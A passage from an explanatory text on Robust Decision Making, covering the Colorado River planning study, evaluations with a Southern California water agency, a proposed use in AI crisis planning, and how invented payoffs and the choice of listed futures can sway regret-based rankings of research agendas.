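The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the southwestern United States. For a planning study published in 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used RDM to look about 50 years ahead. Analysts combined different river flows, levels of demand and operating rules into 23,508 futures and simulated the existing system in each. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, a large reservoir, above 1,000 feet. The system was likely to miss this goal if the river's long-term flow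 fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and its flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million.

The analysts then tested adaptive plans, which start with some actions and fix in advance when to add more. In the simulations, managers carried out the next project on a list, such as water reuse or desalination, when the levels of two reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years fell below set thresholds. A later RAND study compared these plans with keeping the existing system, which caused high regret in dry futures, and with building everything at once, which caused high regret in wet ones. The adaptive plans did reasonably well in both, but still built too little in some of the driest futures and too much in some of the wettest. More sensitive thresholds prevented more shortages but could cost more, so the states still had to decide how much a reliable supply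 was worth.

The study reached the second step of the ladder of benefits, changing decisions, because the states and the bureau then developed the options with the least regret, although some of those might have gone ahead anyway. The finding that adaptive plans do better comes from the same simulations that the analysts used to design them, and it will be decades before anyone knows how well the real river system has coped.

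Researchers have evaluated the method more directly with the smaller Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California. MEDIATION's *Robust Decision Making*, a briefing on climate adaptation, describes how Lempert and a colleague examined the effect of climate change on the agency's 2005 water plan. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) summarizes workshops with the agency. Workshops can show whether managers understand such an analysis and want to use it, but not whether their customers get a better water supply. The fishery experiment in an earlier section is closer to a test of decisions, but it judged strategies by their performance across simulated futures. No known study compares agencies that used RDM with similar agencies that did not.

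In AI policy, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes that governments use RDM to choose which emergency capabilities to build. Governments would favor capabilities that are valuable in many futures or that protect cheaply against the worst ones, and would review their choices when conditions reach signposts agreed in advance. The paper does not report a trial of this approach.

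A safety nonprofit would find the full method hard to copy. The Colorado analysts had a detailed model of the river that the bureau already used for planning, but nobody has a comparable model of how research reduces the risk from AI. Building system models is expensive even where the science is good, which often makes RDM unaffordable. The nonprofit could still take the inexpensive steps of asking what would make each plan fail, choosing signposts, and writing down what it would do if one changed.

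### How much depends on invented numbers

The payoffs in the three-agenda example are made up, and the result depends on them. Under the first group's probabilities, theory is the best choice only if its payoff in the late future is above 7.2, and no one can reliably tell a 9 from a 7 on such a scale. The theorists would probably also supply the 9 themselves. If the staff treat 5.7 as a measurement, they will become more confident without being better informed.

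People who choose without numbers still make assumptions about payoffs and probabilities, but nobody can check them. With the table, a skeptic can point to the 9 and ask what the theorists would have to prove, who would use the result, and why that would be worth more than anything the monitor could do. The staff should report how far each number can move before the decision changes, and spend their time on the few that could plausibly move that far. If the preferred agenda changes with every small adjustment, the staff will have to decide on grounds other than the model.

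Another weakness of regret is that it depends on which futures people list and ignores how likely they are. Suppose someone adds a fourth future in which governments halt AI development for decades, with payoffs of 12 for theory, 1 for monitoring and 5 for infrastructure. The largest regrets become 6, 11 and 7, so theory now wins, even if everyone thinks a halt has a 1% chance. Removing the late future from the original table would make monitoring the winner, with zero regret. Whoever writes the list can therefore decide the result without changing any payoffs. The staff could guard against this by agreeing on the futures before anyone scores the agendas. They could also set a minimum probability for including a future, although that brings back some of the argument about probabilities that regret was supposed to avoid.
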